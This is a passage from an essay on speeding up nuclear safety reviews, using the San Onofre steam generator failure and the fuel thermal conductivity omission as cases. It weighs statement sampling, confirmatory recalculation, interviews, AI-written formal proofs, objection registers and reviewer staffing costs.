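The check in the first row is a good use of time because one person can find out in less than two working days whether an applicant has been generally careless. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the document, so 150 statements would also be enough for an application with 60,000 statements if 2 percent were wrong. But finding nothing wrong in the sample shows only that the full 5,000 statements probably contain fewer than 100 errors, and one of those could be a wrong leak limit.

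A reviewer can compare a number with its source in five minutes if the applicant has supplied a link, but deciding whether the source is any good takes much longer. At eight hours per statement, the sample of 150 would take 1,200 hours and the sample of 2,250 would take 18,000, more than half of a 30,000-hour review.

A better plan is to combine random sampling with the risk ranking. If the main safety claims rest on 500 of the 5,000 statements, reviewers could check all 500 and a random 150 of the rest. This takes 650 checks instead of 2,250. An error among the other 4,500 statements has only about a 3 percent chance of being in the sample, so the plan depends on choosing the 500 well.

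How the regulator responds to errors matters as much as finding them. A sample of 150 statements contains, on average, three of the 100 wrong ones. If the applicant corrects only those three, 97 remain. The regulator should therefore send the application back for a full check if the sample is bad, then draw a new sample when it returns.

### Doing the calculation again

A confirmatory calculation tests the applicant's result without relying on how well the applicant describes it. For example, the NRC did one for the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, though only after the plant was damaged.

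On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked in one of the plant's steam generators. Mitsubishi had designed the generator, and the plant's owner, Southern California Edison, had installed it less than one operating cycle earlier. Each generator had 9,727 tubes carrying hot radioactive water from the reactor to boil the clean water around them. Tubes had vibrated and rubbed against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The leak released very little radioactivity, but Edison permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

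Tubes of this kind start to vibrate violently if steam and water flow past them above a critical speed. The designer divides the expected speed by the critical speed, and the result has to stay below 1. Mitsubishi's results did not exceed 0.5, which seemed to leave plenty of margin. After the leak, an inspection team built its own model with a different computer code, as described in the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012). For one tube that all three of the models below covered, the peak speeds were:

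| Model | Peak speed, meters per second |
|---|---|
| Mitsubishi's design code | 2.5 |
| NRC's model | 5.2 |
| Mitsubishi's model, using the same code as the NRC | 5.6 |

If the critical speed stays the same, doubling the flow speed raises the ratio of flow speed to critical speed from 0.5 to 1, which leaves no margin. Westinghouse and the French company Areva also calculated much higher flow speeds than the design code had given. The NRC team concluded that modeling errors had left the generators without enough margin.

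Mitsubishi had a validation report that found its code suitable for predicting the flow. It also told the inspectors that it had multiplied the speeds by 1.5 to be conservative, but the NRC team found that the code needed this factor just to match test data. Reading the documents more carefully might not have revealed this. An AI tool would probably have copied the word "conservative" into the safety analysis and cited the right document.

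The case also shows a limit of reviewing only changes. Edison had assessed the new generators under the rule that lets plants make some changes without asking the NRC first. The inspectors judged that Edison had reviewed the major design changes properly, though they left open a question about the method for calculating stress. Nobody had to show the NRC a second calculation of the flow before the plant started up.

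Independent calculations still fail if they all omit the same physics. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages in a reactor, so its center gets hotter. Fuel suppliers' older codes left this effect out because early test data were inconclusive. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a February NRC meeting, records a staff estimate that the effect ranged from little or nothing to 200 or 300 degrees, depending on the case. In 2009 the NRC had warned that the metal tubes around the fuel could get hotter in an accident than earlier analyses had predicted.

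The fuel codes could look accurate despite the omission because suppliers had adjusted them to match measurements of the gas that fuel releases. A code could therefore predict the gas correctly while still getting the temperature wrong. Measurements from the 1990s onward in a research reactor at Halden, Norway, showed that the omitted effect was real. Similarly, a reviewer who recalculated the cooling tank using the applicant's 90 percent would repeat the applicant's mistake. The reviewer has to choose the important inputs independently, and some questions need a new test.

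Members of the advisory committee were nevertheless glad that the NRC had its own fuel code. One said that without it they would have had little confidence in the explanations from suppliers and plant owners. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, added that in some other areas the agency had no analysis of its own. The NRC can't recalculate everything, so it makes sense to recalculate a few results with thin margins, especially those that depend on a single company's code. Power uprates are good candidates because they reduce margins. Problems with an emergency cooling analysis at the Maine Yankee plant led the NRC (1997) to re-examine how its staff reviewed computer codes and uprates.

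### Questioning the engineers in person

At San Onofre, some people doubted the design code long before the leak. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had questioned the code's results and its suitability "on numerous occasions" but eventually accepted the design. Consultants to Mitsubishi had also raised concerns, and the company did not rigorously evaluate all of them. Engineers seldom put such doubts in the final safety document. A reviewer who had privately asked each of these staff members and consultants which result they trusted least might have learned of the doubts about the code in an afternoon.

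Written questions are becoming less useful for checking whether an applicant's engineer understands the plant, because the applicant can have AI write a good answer. An engineer questioned in person, at first without documents or tools, has to reason about the plant. Reviewers could ask, for example, what operators would notice first if water were dripping to the floor instead of returning to the tank. After that, the engineer should be free to open the files, because running a reactor doesn't require working from memory.

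Conversations can also save reading time. Dallas suggests that the company present its case at a meeting so the inspector understands it faster, but advises caution about anything the inspector has to take on trust. If no supporting evidence exists, an inspector may accept a spoken assurance in some circumstances, such as when the case does not depend on it or it concerns a plain matter of fact. The record should name the person who gave the assurance. If the point is central to the case, the company has to supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work.

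Interviews show whether designers understand their own design, but they can miss a mistaken belief that everyone shares. Designers had long assumed that steam generator tubes were too stiff to vibrate dangerously in the plane of their bends. San Onofre was the first American plant where they did. An interview before 2012 might not have exposed the mistake, because even a very good engineer could have explained confidently why the tubes would not vibrate this way.

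### Which evidence can a machine check?

Some parts of a safety case need hardly any human reading because a computer can check them. The strictest of these is a formal proof, which uses logic to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone has tested.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

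AI can safely write these proofs even though it makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A regulator could run the checker itself. Its reviewers would then need to read only the statement of what was proved, which might be ten pages even if the proof ran to 100,000 lines.

Those ten pages need careful reading. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof applies only to its own model of the system and its own specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs show that programs don't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 specified starting points, on a modeled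 processor and operating system. The proofs don't show that the programs do the right thing. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

Suppose a program should shut down a reactor when its coolant goes above 750°C. A proof can show that the program always does so in the model. But if someone confuses the operating range with the safety limit and writes 850°C in the specification, the proof will still succeed, and the reactor will shut down too late.

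Most of a safety case is not software, but a computer can still check some of it. The table gives a rough division for a plant like the one with the cooling tank.

| Part of the case | What a computer can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown program acts at the set temperature | Prove it | Whether the temperature is right and the sensors work |
| The tank loses 180 tonnes of water | Recalculate it | Whether 90 percent of the steam really returns |
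| Every chapter uses the same return figure | Compare the chapters | Whether the figure is right |
| The steel plate represents the wall | Find both descriptions | Whether the differences matter |
| Operators will notice a falling water level | Simulate the alarms | How tired or distracted people will act |

Recalculation is probably the most useful of these for reactor reviews. If applicants submitted their calculations as files that run, a reviewer could take a minute to change 90 percent to 60 and see the claim fail. Software could also check what passes from one calculation to the next. NRC inspectors who visited Mitsubishi found that the company had fed the flow code's output into the vibration code without verifying that the output met the company's own design requirements. A computer can make that check every time if an engineer has first defined exactly what each number means.

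*Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes two kinds of support that British inspectors already look for in safety software. These are "production excellence" (good work by the developer) and "independent confidence building" (separate checks). A proof that the regulator can rerun fits well into the second category, but it doesn't replace tests on the real equipment, because a sensor can fail in ways that the proof's model leaves out.

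### Making objections part of the review

Defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt that Rushby recommends, give reviewers a way to organize what they find. An objection can attack a claim directly, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects the two. These examples for the tank are invented:

| Target | Objection | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A similar plant's tank ran low after 50 hours in a test | A difference between the plants that explains the result |
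| The evidence | The laboratory's flow meter may have read too high | The meter's calibration record |
| The reasoning | The plate was smooth, but the wall has welds and brackets | A test on a section of the real wall |

Each objection stays open until the applicant answers it with evidence, and the reviewer can then object to the answer. Suppose the applicant tests a piece of wall with welds and finds that 80 percent of the water returns. The tank would then lose 360 tonnes, which is within its reserve of 450. But if the test piece had no brackets, the reviewer can keep the objection open. At the end, the safety evaluation would list any remaining doubts and explain why the regulator accepts them.

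Keeping a register of defeaters takes more effort than writing an ordinary list of questions, but it can save time later. A new reviewer can see which doubts a retired colleague had and what settled them, and the next plant with the same kind of tank has to answer the same objections. At San Onofre, the concerns of Edison's staff and Mitsubishi's consultants were in effect defeaters, and a register that the NRC could inspect would have made it harder to accept the design without resolving them.

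AI can make this method generate more material than reviewers can check. In one night, a reviewer's tool could raise 200 objections to a chapter and the applicant's tool could answer them all. Reviewers should therefore keep the list short, choose objections that would overturn an important claim, and close each one only after looking at the test, calculation or drawing that the answer cites. The number of closed objections is weak evidence that a safety case is sound, because even if 19 out of 20 are closed, the last could overturn an important claim, and the list omits any objection that nobody thought of.

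### Adding reviewers

All these methods need time from the same reviewers, so the most direct solution is to add more reviewers. At 1,481 hours per person, the 60,000 hours for one large application take about 41 reviewers a year. At the NRC's full rate of $337 an hour, that costs about $20 million. Three months of delay cost the same amount in the earlier example of a company that had borrowed $1 billion at 8 percent. Developers of advanced reactors pay less than half the full rate, so Congress would have to provide some of the money, but review costs far less than leaving a reactor idle.

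New staff add little review capacity in their first year. Suppose a recruit does 30 percent of an experienced reviewer's work in that year and takes up 20 percent of a colleague's time. The net gain is about 150 hours per recruit, so hiring 41 people adds only about 6,000 hours. A regulator that waits for the applications to arrive before hiring will be short of reviewers when it needs them most, as the AEC was in the 1960s. Contractors can help sooner. ONR uses them for technical advice but does not let them make regulatory decisions, and regulators also have to make sure their contractors don't work for the applicant.

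Difficult technical problems are good training. At the 2013 meeting on fuel, committee member Stephen Schultz urged the NRC to spread the investigation among its staff so that a new generation could learn from it. Confirmatory calculations also train staff, because an engineer who has built a model of a cooling system knows which assumptions to question in the next one.

Keeping experienced reviewers is the fastest way to protect capacity. A retention payment of $50,000 a year comes to about $34 per hour of review work. Some recipients would have stayed anyway. If only one in four would otherwise have left, each hour saved costs about $135, well under half the full hourly rate. Pay may not persuade someone who is leaving because of politics or workload, so the NRC would need to ask departing staff why they are going. It could also start using the new hiring and pay powers that were still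 unused as of July 2026.
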